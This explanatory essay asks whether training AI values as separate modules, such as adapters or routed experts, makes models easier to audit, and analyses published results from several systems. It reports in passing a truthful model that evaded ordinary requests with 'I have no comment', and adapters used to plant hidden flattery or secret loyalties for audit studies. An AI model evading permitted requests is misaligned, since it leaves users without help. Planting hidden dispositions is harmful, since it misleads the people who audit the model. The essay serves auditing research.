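# Does splitting values into separately trained modules make them easier to audit?

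## What a value module is and what an auditor needs from it

A value module is a set of parameters that developers train for one value, such as honesty, and can switch on or off separately from the rest of an AI system. Most language models have no such modules, because their developers train a single network for everything at once. In a few research systems, developers instead train one component per value and combine the components when the model runs. An auditor's job is to investigate systematically what values a model has and what is hidden in it. Modules are attractive for this work because an auditor concerned with honesty could perhaps examine only the honesty component.

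The best-known list of values for AI assistants is "helpful, honest and harmless", which Askell and colleagues proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains the terms roughly as follows: a helpful assistant tries to answer all non-harmful questions, an honest one gives accurate information (including about itself), and a harmless one neither causes offence nor gives dangerous assistance.

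Suppose a company adds three small components to an existing language model, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) describes a system much like this. An auditor receives all the files and is asked whether the system is honest. The auditor examines the honesty component and finds nothing wrong. That answers the question only if nothing else in the system affects honesty. The helpfulness component may have trained the model to sound sure when it is guessing. The original model may have been prone to dishonest answers before the components were added. The mechanism that combines the components may also give the honesty component almost no weight on exactly the questions where it is hard to be honest.

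### Adapters and the shared trunk

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives from the previous layer by these matrices. Developers first train the numbers on a large amount of text. Then they usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as honest answers to awkward questions. Full fine-tuning can change every number, so ten specialised versions take up as much storage as ten models.

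Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original matrix W0 untouched and trained only a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices. Such a removable correction is an adapter. In the notation of Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, the corrected matrix is

W = W0 + AB

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank of the adapter, and developers keep it small. In LLaMA-2 7B, the model that Kashyap and colleagues started from, the layers have a width of 4,096, so a square matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A and B hold 32,768 numbers each, for a total of 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original matrix. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough in GPT-3,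 where the full rank is as high as 12,288. One of their adapters took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model.

Low rank also restricts what an adapter can do to a matrix. B reduces the incoming vector to r numbers and A turns those into a change in the output, so a rank-8 adapter responds to only eight directions in its input. Adapters can still hold something like a value. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), rank-64 adapters were enough to make a 70-billion-parameter model flatter users, oppose AI regulation or hold a secret geopolitical loyalty.

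The shared trunk is the part of the model that stays active regardless of which modules are on. When the modules are adapters, the trunk is the original model, which typically holds more than 99% of the parameters.

### Mixtures of experts and routers

A mixture of experts divides a network from the start. In an ordinary model, every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through the same large block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with many parallel blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes how the layer chooses and combines them. A small matrix called the router multiplies the token's vector to produce one score per expert. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to add up the experts' outputs.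 *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 experts for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2.

These networks have a trunk too. Attention layers process every token, and some designs add shared experts, which *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes as active for every token and meant to capture common features. The model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) has 31.7 billion parameters, of which about 3.3 billion are active for any given token. Each mixture layer has 128 routed experts, six of them active, plus one shared expert. Across all 23 such layers, the active routed experts total about 1.4 billion parameters, so the other 1.9 billion, well over half of the active parameters, are the same for every token.

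In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, nobody decides what each expert specialises in. Systems with value modules also use a router, but their designers assign each component a job. Campbell and colleagues, for instance, train one adapter per type of harm, and their router sends a whole draft response to one of the adapters.

### Features, superposition and ablation

An auditor reading a module has to find meaningful units inside it. Single neurons are poor candidates, so interpretability researchers work with features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to some property of the input or output. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning that many were present at once, a network stored only the two most important. When each feature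 was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five in a pentagon, with some interference between them, an arrangement called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues by the pigeonhole principle that when there are more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron, so neurons must respond to several.

Ablation avoids the problem of reading a component by switching it off and measuring what the model can no longer do. Neuroscientists use a stricter version called double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applied this test to small networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, silencing groups of neurons produced no double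 dissociation between two unrelated tasks (an index of 0.00). Silencing suitably chosen directions in the same activity gave an index of 0.47, which shows that two functions can be separable without occupying separate neurons.

### Separate training, separate storage, separate function

A value module can be separate in three ways that are easy to confuse. It has separate training if developers trained it on its own data in its own run, separate storage if its parameters are in their own file or block, and separate function if it governs its own value and no other part of the system does. An auditor can confirm separate training from training logs and separate storage from a directory listing. But the auditor relies on separate function, which only experiments on behaviour can establish.

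A network can learn to do things its training data doesn't cover. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on only five of the ten handwritten digits. It also reconstructed the other five with low error. An adapter trained on honest answers could likewise pick up a polite tone or a habit of refusing.

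The honesty adapter could also learn less than its label suggests. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found in controlled settings that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities. The model usually learned a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few steps of further training could restore an ability that seemed lost. However, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that new circuits did emerge on tasks where fine-tuning improves performance. Still, if honesty training mostly produces wrappers, the adapter holds something like a switch for the ability to tell true from false, and the ability itself remains in the trunk.

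Separate storage is no better a guide to separate function. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network from two sub-networks. Each received its own digit and needed to pass on to the other only whether that digit was odd or even. This setup strongly favored specialization, yet on two of the three measures the sub-networks began to specialize only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between them existed. These are toy networks, so the 1% figure shouldn't be applied to language models. But an adapter has no such limit on its connection to the trunk. Its output is added directly to the trunk's, and every later layer works on the sum.

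### Four tests of a useful module

An auditor can rely on a value module to the extent that it passes four tests.

- Selectivity: switching the module on changes its own value and little else.
- Removal: switching it off removes that value's effect from the system.
- Stability: its behaviour stays the same when other modules are on.
- Readability: an auditor can inspect its contents and learn what it does.

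Selectivity and stability have a formal counterpart in research on combining fine-tuned models. Write θ0 for the original weights, τi for the change that training on task i makes to them, and αi for the strength at which someone adds that change. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, define weight disentanglement by the condition that, for every input x belonging to task i,

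f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + … + αTτT) = f(x; θ0 + αiτi)

and that on inputs belonging to no task the model behaves as if nobody had added anything. In words, the other changes make no difference on task i's ground. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) turns the gap between the two sides into a disentanglement error that anyone can measure, and adds the caution that a model may satisfy the condition and still perform badly.

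Liu and colleagues prove that the condition holds, under a linear approximation, if different tasks use different internal features, but they say this rarely happens in practice. When two tasks share a feature, the change made for one generally disturbs the other. The condition is even harder to meet for values, because the definition gives each task its own inputs and values share theirs. A question about removing a mole at home, for example, calls for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty at once, and no set of inputs involves honesty alone.

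Failures of stability can be small enough to miss. *Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) studied an agent that scores job descriptions and whose modules are passages of text in a prompt. Adding one irrelevant entry to a shared rules file raised the average candidate-job match score by 0.17 on a five-point scale but changed no final recommendations. The experiment covers only 12 job descriptions and one model, and it tested text modules rather than weight modules, but it illustrates how checking only final decisions can miss interference.

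Subtracting AB restores W0 exactly, but this removes only what the adapter contributed. Any disposition the trunk already had remains, so the removal test is less trivial for adapters than it looks.

The individual columns of A have no fixed meaning, which makes a module harder to read. For any invertible r-by-r matrix M, the pairs (A, B) and (AM, M⁻¹B) have the same product. Elhage and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in word embeddings. A small module is quicker to search than a large one, but the auditor still has to find the meaningful directions in it.

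### The effect matrix and leakage

An effect matrix records how each module changes each value's score. It has one row per module and one column per value, and each entry is the change, in points, when that module alone is added to the trunk. The numbers below are invented. Here is a clean system:

| Module switched on | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +20 | 0 | −1 |
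| Harmlessness | −1 | +18 | 0 |
| Honesty | 0 | +1 | +15 |

And here is a leaky one:

| Module switched on | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +20 | −8 | −6 |
| Harmlessness | −9 | +10 | +7 |
| Honesty | −2 | +5 | +6 |

Béna and Goodman score a module's specialization as its own effect minus its other effect, divided by the sum of the two. If we ignore signs and add the other two entries in the honesty row together, the score is (15 − 1) / (15 + 1) = 0.88 for the clean system and (6 − 7) / (6 + 7) = −0.08 for the leaky one.

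To audit honesty, however, an auditor needs the whole honesty column, which shows how each module affects honesty. In the leaky system, the helpfulness module changes honesty by −6, the harmlessness module by +7, and the honesty module by +6. An auditor who studies only the honesty module would miss that the harmlessness module raises honesty more and that the helpfulness module cancels the honesty module's effect.

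The matrix omits the trunk's own score and any interaction between modules. If the trunk alone scores 55 on honesty, the clean modules raise it to about 69, so most of the system's honesty comes from outside the modules. In the leaky system, all three modules together should bring honesty to 62 if their effects are additive. If the measured score were 50, no single module would account for the 12-point gap. Finding such gaps requires testing the modules in combination.

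Leakage can leave a function outside its assigned module, or give a module functions that nobody assigned to it. The +7 is an example of both, since part of the honesty function sits in the harmlessness module. When a function sits outside its module, a clean inspection of that module is falsely reassuring. When a module has extra functions, switching it off removes those too. Leakage into the trunk never shows up as an off-diagonal entry. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting for how often a module's training data also updates the always-active core. Turning it up makes the model more competent in that module's subject but weakens the separation.

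Some off-diagonal effects may come from the values themselves, so it may be wrong to ask for a perfectly diagonal matrix. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* points out that if harm is never in a person's best interest, and failing to act in that interest is always harmful, then helpfulness and harmlessness reduce to one criterion. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) says it is still debated whether the three values mostly compete or mostly support one another.

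### Capability and disposition

A capability is what a model can do, while a disposition is what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls dispositions propensities and covers 28 of them, including ten values such as benevolence, security and power. More of a capability helps or at least does no harm, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models success as highest when a propensity is within an ideal band and lower on either side. For example, a system with too little risk aversion is reckless, and one with too much is paralysed. A large positive entry in an effect matrix could therefore mean that a module has pushed a propensity past its ideal band.

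Results on removing a capability, such as knowledge of virology, carry over to values only with an extra argument. Removing a capability leaves a model unable to do something, whereas a model that loses a disposition to be honest can still tell the truth but does so less reliably.

### The case for splitting and the case against

The argument for splitting values into modules is that it helps auditors in three ways. They have a smaller object to inspect. They can run the same prompts with the module on and off and compare the results. And each module can have its own version history, so if a company changes only its helpfulness adapter, the earlier audit of the honesty adapter might still be valid. This third benefit requires the model's honesty to stay the same when other modules change, and a new helpfulness adapter can alter it even if the honesty adapter is unchanged.

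However, the trunk does most of the computing, and the router sets how much each module counts. If the router gives the honesty module a weight of 0.05 on questions about the company's own products, the answers can be misleading even if the module is flawless. The auditor therefore has to examine the router for dispositions too. Separately learned pieces also don't necessarily combine. *Position* (2025) shows that, in a simplified model, adding together the adapters for two relations does not produce correct answers to questions that chain them.

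The two hypotheses predict different measurements. If splitting helps, effect matrices should be nearly diagonal, even with other modules on, and auditors who have the modules should find planted behaviours more often than auditors who have only the merged model. If the trunk and the router mostly determine behaviour, switching off all three modules should leave most of the system's honesty or dishonesty in place, and access to the modules should make little difference to what auditors find.

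## Systems built from separate value modules, and what their own tests show

Four research groups have built language models with a separate component for each value or each type of harm, and have published test scores. The models are small by current standards, with between 124 million and about 15 billion parameters. The groups wanted better behaviour rather than easier auditing, but their tables contain enough numbers to replace the invented effect matrices with real ones.

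### How the systems train and combine their modules

In *H3Fusion*, Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues (2024) started with three copies of LLaMA-2 7B. They trained one on 20,000 instructions with helpful responses, one on 27,186 pairs of questions and safe answers, and one on half of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In each copy they changed only the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that a mixture of experts has several versions of. The attention layers therefore stayed identical, so the three sets of blocks could be combined as experts in one network of 15.4 billion parameters. A router selects two of the three experts to run at each layer.

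Tekin and colleagues then trained the assembled network again on all three datasets mixed together, which changed the experts as well as the router. The honesty expert in the finished system therefore differs from the one produced by honesty training, and an auditor who examined the expert before assembly would have to examine it again.

Kashyap and colleagues' TrinityX uses the same datasets and trunk, but keeps the trunk frozen and trains a separate low-rank module for each value. At every feed-forward layer, a router takes the trunk's hidden state (the vector for the current token) and produces a probability for each of the three modules. Each module also has a weight that is the same for every input. The three probabilities sum to one, as do the three weights. The layer multiplies each module's output by its probability and its weight, then adds the results to the trunk's state.

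The same group's next system, AlignX, computes the blend differently. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, fine-tuned one copy of the trunk per value, with a system prompt that stated the value. From each copy they took the change in its weights and its average internal activity, and compressed the two into a short numerical signature. For each question, a router ranks three experts, and a "calibration" score then sets how much each one contributes. The score is 0.6 times a fractal dimension, which measures how intricate a pattern of activity is, plus 0.4 times a measure of how tightly the activity clusters. Neither measure depends directly on what is at stake in the question.

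IBM's harm adapters, which Campbell and colleagues described in September 2026, work on finished drafts. The trunk, a Granite 3.3 model, writes a response. A router, itself an adapter, then classifies the draft as harmless or as one of six types of harm: profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence, or a general class for other harm. A trigger phrase switches on the matching adapter, which rewrites the draft. The adapter affects only the tokens after that phrase, so the system can reuse the trunk's earlier computations on the conversation.

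The fifth system, the Stable Value Guidance Transformer, has a single module, for safety, beside a frozen trunk. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, trained it in three stages:

1. An encoder and a one-layer classifier learn to recognise harmful text on its own.
2. The encoder learns to judge a response in light of its prompt, because the same answer can be safe after one question and harmful after another.
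3. With the encoder and classifier now frozen, a generator learns to turn their output into "bridge tokens", a handful of artificial vectors that sit after the prompt and that the trunk's later layers attend to like ordinary words.

When the model runs, the module reads the trunk's hidden state at a middle-to-late layer, compresses it to 128 or 256 numbers, and scores it for harm. The gradient of that score shows which direction would make the state safer, and the generator uses that direction to build the bridge tokens. The module refreshes them every five tokens, keeping 80% of the old values so that the guidance changes gradually.

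### The router sets the trade-off

TrinityX's combination rule is simple enough to work through by hand. Write πi for the router's probability for module i, γi for the module's fixed weight and yi for its output. The combined output is

y = π1γ1y1 + π2γ2y2 + π3γ3y3

Suppose someone asks how to remove a mole at home, and the router assigns 0.5 to helpfulness, 0.3 to harmlessness and 0.2 to honesty. Suppose also that one direction in the hidden state makes the model more likely to answer (positive) or decline (negative). Along this direction, the helpfulness module outputs +1, the harmlessness module −1 and the honesty module 0. The two versions of the system below differ only in their fixed weights. All the numbers are invented.

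| Module | Router probability | Fixed weight, version A | Product, A | Fixed weight, version B | Product, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Harmlessness | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| Honesty | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0.080 |

In version A the net push is 0.250 − 0.075 = +0.175, towards answering. In version B it is 0.100 − 0.120 = −0.020, slightly towards declining. The three modules are identical in both versions, so an auditor who compared only the module files would conclude that nothing had changed. The products add up to 0.375 in version A and 0.300 in version B, so the fixed weights affect how much influence the modules have relative to the trunk as well as to each other.

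Kashyap and colleagues don't make clear where TrinityX's fixed weights come from. In their description of the method, they compute the weights from each module's similarity to a "reference" module that they don't identify. In their list of settings, the weights start at 1.0 and change during training according to each module's error. Either way, the balance between values is calculated rather than chosen by a person.

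The published scores are consistent with the example. Both H3Fusion and TrinityX have an optional "gating loss", an extra training penalty meant to make the router choose more decisively (in H3Fusion, to choose the expert that matches the type of question). With this loss added, TrinityX's helpfulness score fell from 93.33 to 87.02, its truthfulness score rose from 75.00 to 77.44, and its share of unsafe answers fell from 23.17% to 22.87%. In H3Fusion, helpfulness fell from 72.00 to 70.00, truthfulness rose from 39.85 to 43.28, and unsafe answers fell from 30.4% to 27.6%. At least in H3Fusion, the experts were training at the same time, so the router may not account for all of these changes.

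The router doesn't always send questions to the expert its designers would expect. Tekin and colleagues plotted which experts were active for each type of question after adding the gating loss. Helpfulness and safety questions went mostly to their own experts, but truthfulness questions went to the helpfulness and safety experts together. An auditor who wanted to know how H3Fusion handles questions about facts would therefore learn little from the expert labeled "truthful". The router has fewer than 13,000 new weights, in a network of 15.4 billion parameters, so an auditor could at least copy them out and compare them between versions quickly.

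### An effect matrix from published scores

Kashyap and colleagues tested each TrinityX module by itself on all three values, which is what an effect matrix requires. They took the tests from H3Fusion. Helpfulness is a win rate: the share of 805 instructions on which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. Harmlessness is the share of answers that a moderation model flagged as unsafe, so lower is better. Honesty is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. These are the scores on LLaMA-2 7B, with the change from the untuned model in brackets:

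| Module | Win rate | Unsafe share | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.75 | 41.03 | 40.66 |
| Helpfulness | 88.98 (+52.23) | 33.33 (−7.70) | 40.65 (−0.01) |
| Harmlessness | 81.50 (+44.75) | 23.10 (−17.93) | 80.17 (+39.51) |
| Honesty | 85.51 (+48.76) | 2.13 (−38.90) | 63.01 (+22.35) |

The honesty module is by far the safest, and the harmlessness module is the most truthful. Both do more for other values than for their own, and on Béna and Goodman's specialization score the harmlessness module gets −0.65 and the honesty module −0.59, compared with 0.74 for the helpfulness module.

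The untuned LLaMA-2 7B was never trained to follow instructions, so training it on almost any set of questions and answers should make it more useful. That would account for much of the 45-to-52-point gain in the first column, but it doesn't explain why honesty and harmlessness appear to have swapped places in the other two columns.

Tekin and colleagues ran the same comparison on their three single-value models, before combining them:

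| Model | Win rate | Unsafe share | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 13.79 | 42.00 | 18.82 |
| Helpful | 66.52 (+52.73) | 46.00 (+4.00) | 26.89 (+8.07) |
| Safe | 59.86 (+46.07) | 33.00 (−9.00) | 32.03 (+13.21) |
| Truthful | 6.80 (−6.99) | 3.20 (−38.80) | 41.10 (+22.28) |

Here too, the truthful model is safer than the safe model, giving unsafe answers 3.20% of the time compared with 33.00%. Tekin and colleagues nevertheless write that the best model for each value is the one trained for it. This is true for truthfulness, where the truthful model scores highest.

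Evasiveness explains the H3Fusion result well. Its truthful model answered "I have no comment" both to a request for help with handwriting and to a question about the scariest way to discipline a dog. It also replied that it couldn't help with a user's first crossword. The moderation model is given only the answer, not the question, so a reply with no content will nearly always pass. The truthful model's win rate of 6.80, about half that of the untuned model, is what one would expect from a model that declines ordinary requests. Tekin and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call the model very cautious. Most of the −38.80 in the effect matrix is probably due to evasiveness that honesty training happened to produce.

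The same explanation doesn't fit TrinityX. A module that answered "I have no comment" to everyday requests could not win 85.51% of comparisons on helpfulness. It could do so only if it evaded dangerous questions and answered the rest, as a good harmlessness module should. Refusal rates on harmless questions, or even average answer lengths, would help settle this, but Kashyap and colleagues report neither.

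The results on other trunks are even more puzzling. On Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and DeepSeek-7B, the honesty module is the best of the three on every measure and the helpfulness module is the worst, even on helpfulness. On Mistral-7B, for instance, the helpfulness module wins 85.17% of comparisons and the honesty module 89.20%. The honesty module is also much less safe on these trunks, where 31% to 34% of its answers are unsafe, compared with 2.13% on LLaMA-2. If these figures are right, a module's effects depend heavily on its trunk, and auditors could learn little from one trunk about the same training recipe on another.

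### How much weight the TrinityX figures can bear

Kashyap and colleagues write that task vectors, their term for the separately trained modules, raised truthfulness from 78.44% to 93.91%. In their table, those numbers are reversed, with 78.44% for task vectors and 93.91% for ordinary fine-tuning. A single misplaced entry can't explain this, because ordinary fine-tuning is more truthful in all six configurations in the table and has the better overall average in five. Taken at face value, the table is evidence against the modular design.

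The stated settings don't match the described architecture either. Each expert supposedly takes a TF-IDF vector of size 500 as input, passes it through 128 hidden units and outputs 64 numbers. (TF-IDF is an old way to represent a document by counting its words and giving rare ones more weight.) But a module inside LLaMA-2 7B has to accept a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and produce one of the same size. A network with the stated dimensions could sort prompts into categories, but it couldn't replace a feed-forward block. The reported memory use of about 1.7 gigabytes is also too low, because the 6.74 billion parameters of LLaMA-2 7B take up about 27 gigabytes at the 32-bit precision that Kashyap and colleagues specify. Finally, the term in the training objective that is supposed to spread weight across the experts has the wrong sign, so as written it would push the router to favour one of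 them.

AlignX reproduces the pattern on LLaMA-2 7B. Its honesty module gave unsafe outputs 6.19% of the time and scored 61.45 on truthfulness, while its harmlessness module gave unsafe outputs 23.25% of the time and scored 76.85. This is weak confirmation, because the same group used the same trunk and datasets. The AlignX paper also has similar problems. As defined, the matrix that compresses each copy's weight changes would have 256 rows and one column for every parameter in the trunk, or about 1.7 trillion entries. The claimed 171.5% gain in win rate matches a comparison between rows labelled "Base Model" (37.45 against H3Fusion's 13.79), rather than between finished systems. On LLaMA-2 7B, the finished AlignX has a lower average score than TrinityX, 51.30 against 55.12.

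The two papers also report different win rates for untuned LLaMA-2 7B, 13.79 and 36.75, on what should be the same benchmarks. Their tables therefore can't be safely compared, and H3Fusion's figures are the better guide where they conflict. The results still show that honesty training can make a model much "safer" than safety training does, at least partly by making it less likely to answer.

### Results from the harm adapters and the safety module

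Campbell and colleagues trained their system in three ways. In the first, they trained each adapter on its own harm, froze it, and then trained the router. In the second, the adapters kept training along with the router. In the third, they trained everything together from scratch, so no adapter had a specialty beforehand. The router did about equally well in all three, with F1 scores above 80% (F1 combines how many of the router's labels are right with how many harmful drafts it catches). Campbell and colleagues explain that the router has its own parameters and its own training loss, so changes to the adapters don't affect it. This means auditors can't treat accurate routing as evidence that the adapters are specialized.

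To test the corrections, they asked a larger language model whether the rewritten response was better than the harmful original. The table shows the averages over the six harm types for the 2-billion-parameter Granite model on one of their three datasets, SafeRLHF, with Llama 70B as judge:

| Set-up | Share of rewrites judged better |
|---|---|
| Untuned Granite, prompted to correct the response | 0.99 |
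| Single adapters, no router | 0.99 |
| Router with frozen adapters | 0.91 |
| Router with adapters that kept training | 0.78 |
| Router and adapters trained together from scratch | 0.85 |

The trunk could already do the task when prompted. Almost any polite rewrite beats a harmful original, so the test can show little about what an adapter adds. Adding the router lowers performance, presumably because it sends some drafts to the wrong adapter or to none. Among the routed versions here, the one with frozen adapters worked best. This is mildly good news for auditors, since an earlier audit of a frozen adapter still describes the same parameters. The differences were smaller with the 8-billion-parameter model.

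Campbell and colleagues published scores by harm type, but they didn't test the violence adapter on biased text or the bias adapter on violent text, so the scores show only how each adapter affects its own type of harm. The system also corrects only one harm per response. If a draft is both violent and bigoted, the router selects one adapter, and the other harm remains unless that adapter happens to remove it. They list this as a limitation and leave the use of several adapters at once to future work.

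The safety module of Chen and colleagues comes closest to a clean row. With Llama-3.2-3B as the trunk, they switched the module on and off and measured several other things besides safety:

| Measure | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (HarmBench) | 67.0% | 18.5% |
| Refusals of harmful requests (HarmBench) | 27.5% | 75.5% |
| Refusals of safe requests that sound harmful (XSTest) | 14.8% | 16.4% |
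| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55% | 53% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 64% | 61% |

Mistaken refusals on XSTest rose by four prompts out of 250, and the MMLU score fell by about 20 questions out of 1,000, which could be chance. The XSTest result is useful because the worry with H3Fusion's truthful model was that it became safer by being evasive. This module made the model refuse far more harmful requests but hardly any more harmless ones.

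The refusal rates need some caution, because Chen and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". In one example, a GPT-2 model that was asked how to destroy a historical artefact replied "I cannot recommend it enough" and went on about preservation resources, which counted as a refusal. The attack figures are more reliable, because four separate judges, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave similar results on 100 of the HarmBench prompts. With the module switched on, they put the attack success rate between 19% and 21%.

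This module is also more readable than the others in a limited sense, because it produces a harm score as the text unfolds, which an auditor could log and compare with the output. On familiar data, the score separated harmful from harmless text well, with an AUROC of 0.963 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations not used to train the module, it fell to 0.794. A simple classifier that read the trunk's activity directly fell much further, from 0.880 to 0.554. The score is therefore less reliable for auditing unfamiliar text, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the classifier fails in roughly 10% of cases, particularly when role-play or multi-step logic hides the intent.

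All of this concerns one value. Chen and colleagues didn't measure honesty, and they say further research is needed on how several competing value modules behave at once.

### One model or several, and the combinations nobody tested

Separate training might be worthwhile even if the modules leak, provided it produces better-behaved systems. In H3Fusion, Tekin and colleagues compared a mixture of experts with a single LLaMA-2 7B trained on all three datasets mixed together. The single model scored 72.00 on helpfulness, 31.6% unsafe and 42.79 on truthfulness. The mixture of experts, with the same training data and number of steps, scored 72.00, 30.4% and 39.85. With both extra loss terms it reached 74.00, 29.0% and 42.05, and after a search over settings 80.00, 28.8% and 41.73. The single model did not get the same search, so the fairest reading is that the two designs were about equal until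 one was tuned further.

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, compares mixing the data for the three values with training a model for each value and then merging the models' parameters. The paper's merging method, which gives unusual parameter values special weight and adapts to each layer, did 2–5% better than data mixing and 1–3% better than earlier merging methods. The published version of *H3Fusion* (Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its mixture of experts outperforms merging approaches by 6.18%. These margins are modest, and merging also gives up what an auditor would want from separate training, because it produces a single set of weights with no module to switch off. If merging is the cheapest way to benefit from value-specific training, developers may well train modules that auditors never see.

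The larger gap for an auditor is that neither group published scores for pairs of modules. Three modules can be on or off in eight combinations, and H3Fusion and TrinityX each have scores for five: none, each module alone, and all three. The other three are the pairs, each of which is the full system with one module removed. So no published result shows what happens to a system's honesty or helpfulness when someone removes its harmlessness module and leaves the others running. In the closest experiment, Tekin and colleagues regularized only H3Fusion's safety expert, without removing it, and expected this to reduce safety. Helpfulness rose by 4 points, unsafe answers rose by 1.4, and truthfulness fell by 1.2.

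If TrinityX's reported scores are accurate, they suggest that pairs of its modules would behave in ways the modules' individual scores don't predict. On LLaMA-2 7B, the complete system gives unsafe answers 30.03% of the time, although two of its three modules score 23.10% and 2.13% alone. Its truthfulness score is 98.66, while no module alone exceeds 80.17. Someone who knew every entry in the effect matrix would have expected a safer and less truthful system. Possible causes include interference between the combined adapters and the router's weighting. The pairs could be tested without new training by setting one module's fixed weight to zero, rescaling the other two to sum to one, and rerunning the same three benchmarks.

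## Modularity scores and whether they track specialization

Testing every combination of modules takes many benchmark runs, and each value needs its own benchmark. It would take less work to compute a modularity score, a single number calculated from the weight files that measures how cleanly a network divides into parts. An auditor also needs to know whether the parts of a high-scoring network do separate jobs. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers and on short tasks for language models, so a "specialized" part in these experiments handles a kind of image or question, not a value.

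### Scores computed from weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the edge between two neurons in neighbouring layers is as heavy as the absolute value of the weight that connects them. An algorithm divides the neurons into k groups while trying to cut as little weight as possible. The score for groups X1 to Xk is

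n-cut = W(X1)/vol(X1) + … + W(Xk)/vol(Xk)

Here W(Xi) is the total weight of the edges that leave group i, and vol(Xi) is the sum of the edge weight attached to each neuron in the group. A lower n-cut means a more modular network. The n-cut divided by k is roughly the share of a group's edge weight that crosses the group's boundary.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a simpler score for a single weight matrix. They assign every row and column to one of k clusters. The clusterability C is the sum of the squared weights whose row and column are in the same cluster, divided by the sum of all the squared weights. Here is an invented matrix with two clusters, A and B:

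| | Output 1 (A) | Output 2 (A) | Output 3 (B) | Output 4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 (A) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 (A) | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 (B) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 4 (B) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The squared weights sum to 9 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 18 inside cluster A, 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14 inside cluster B, and 8 between the clusters, so the clusterability C is 32/40 = 0.8. The n-cut uses absolute weights, which sum to 8 inside A, 6 inside B and 6 between them. Edges inside a cluster count twice, once for each end, so vol(A) = 22 and vol(B) = 18, and the n-cut is 6/22 + 6/18 = 0.61. Half of that is 0.30, so by this measure 30% of the weight crosses the boundary, compared with 20% for clusterability. The two differ because squaring makes small weights count for less.

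If all the weights were the same size, k equal clusters would each contain 1/k² of them, or 1/k in total. Chance is therefore 0.5 for two clusters, 0.25 for four and 0.125 for eight. Golechha and colleagues searched for the best clusters in an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and reached only about 0.6 with two clusters. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, they got 0.60 with two clusters, but 0.24 with four and 0.12 with eight, both slightly below chance.

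Filan and colleagues were more optimistic. They compared each trained network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer, and six well-known image classifiers were more clusterable than nearly all of their shuffled copies. But a statistically clear difference can still be very small. In one experiment with four clusters, seven out of ten digit classifiers were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled copies, yet on average about 50% of the weight crossed a cluster boundary in the trained networks, compared with 51% in the copies (average n-cuts of 2.000 and 2.042).

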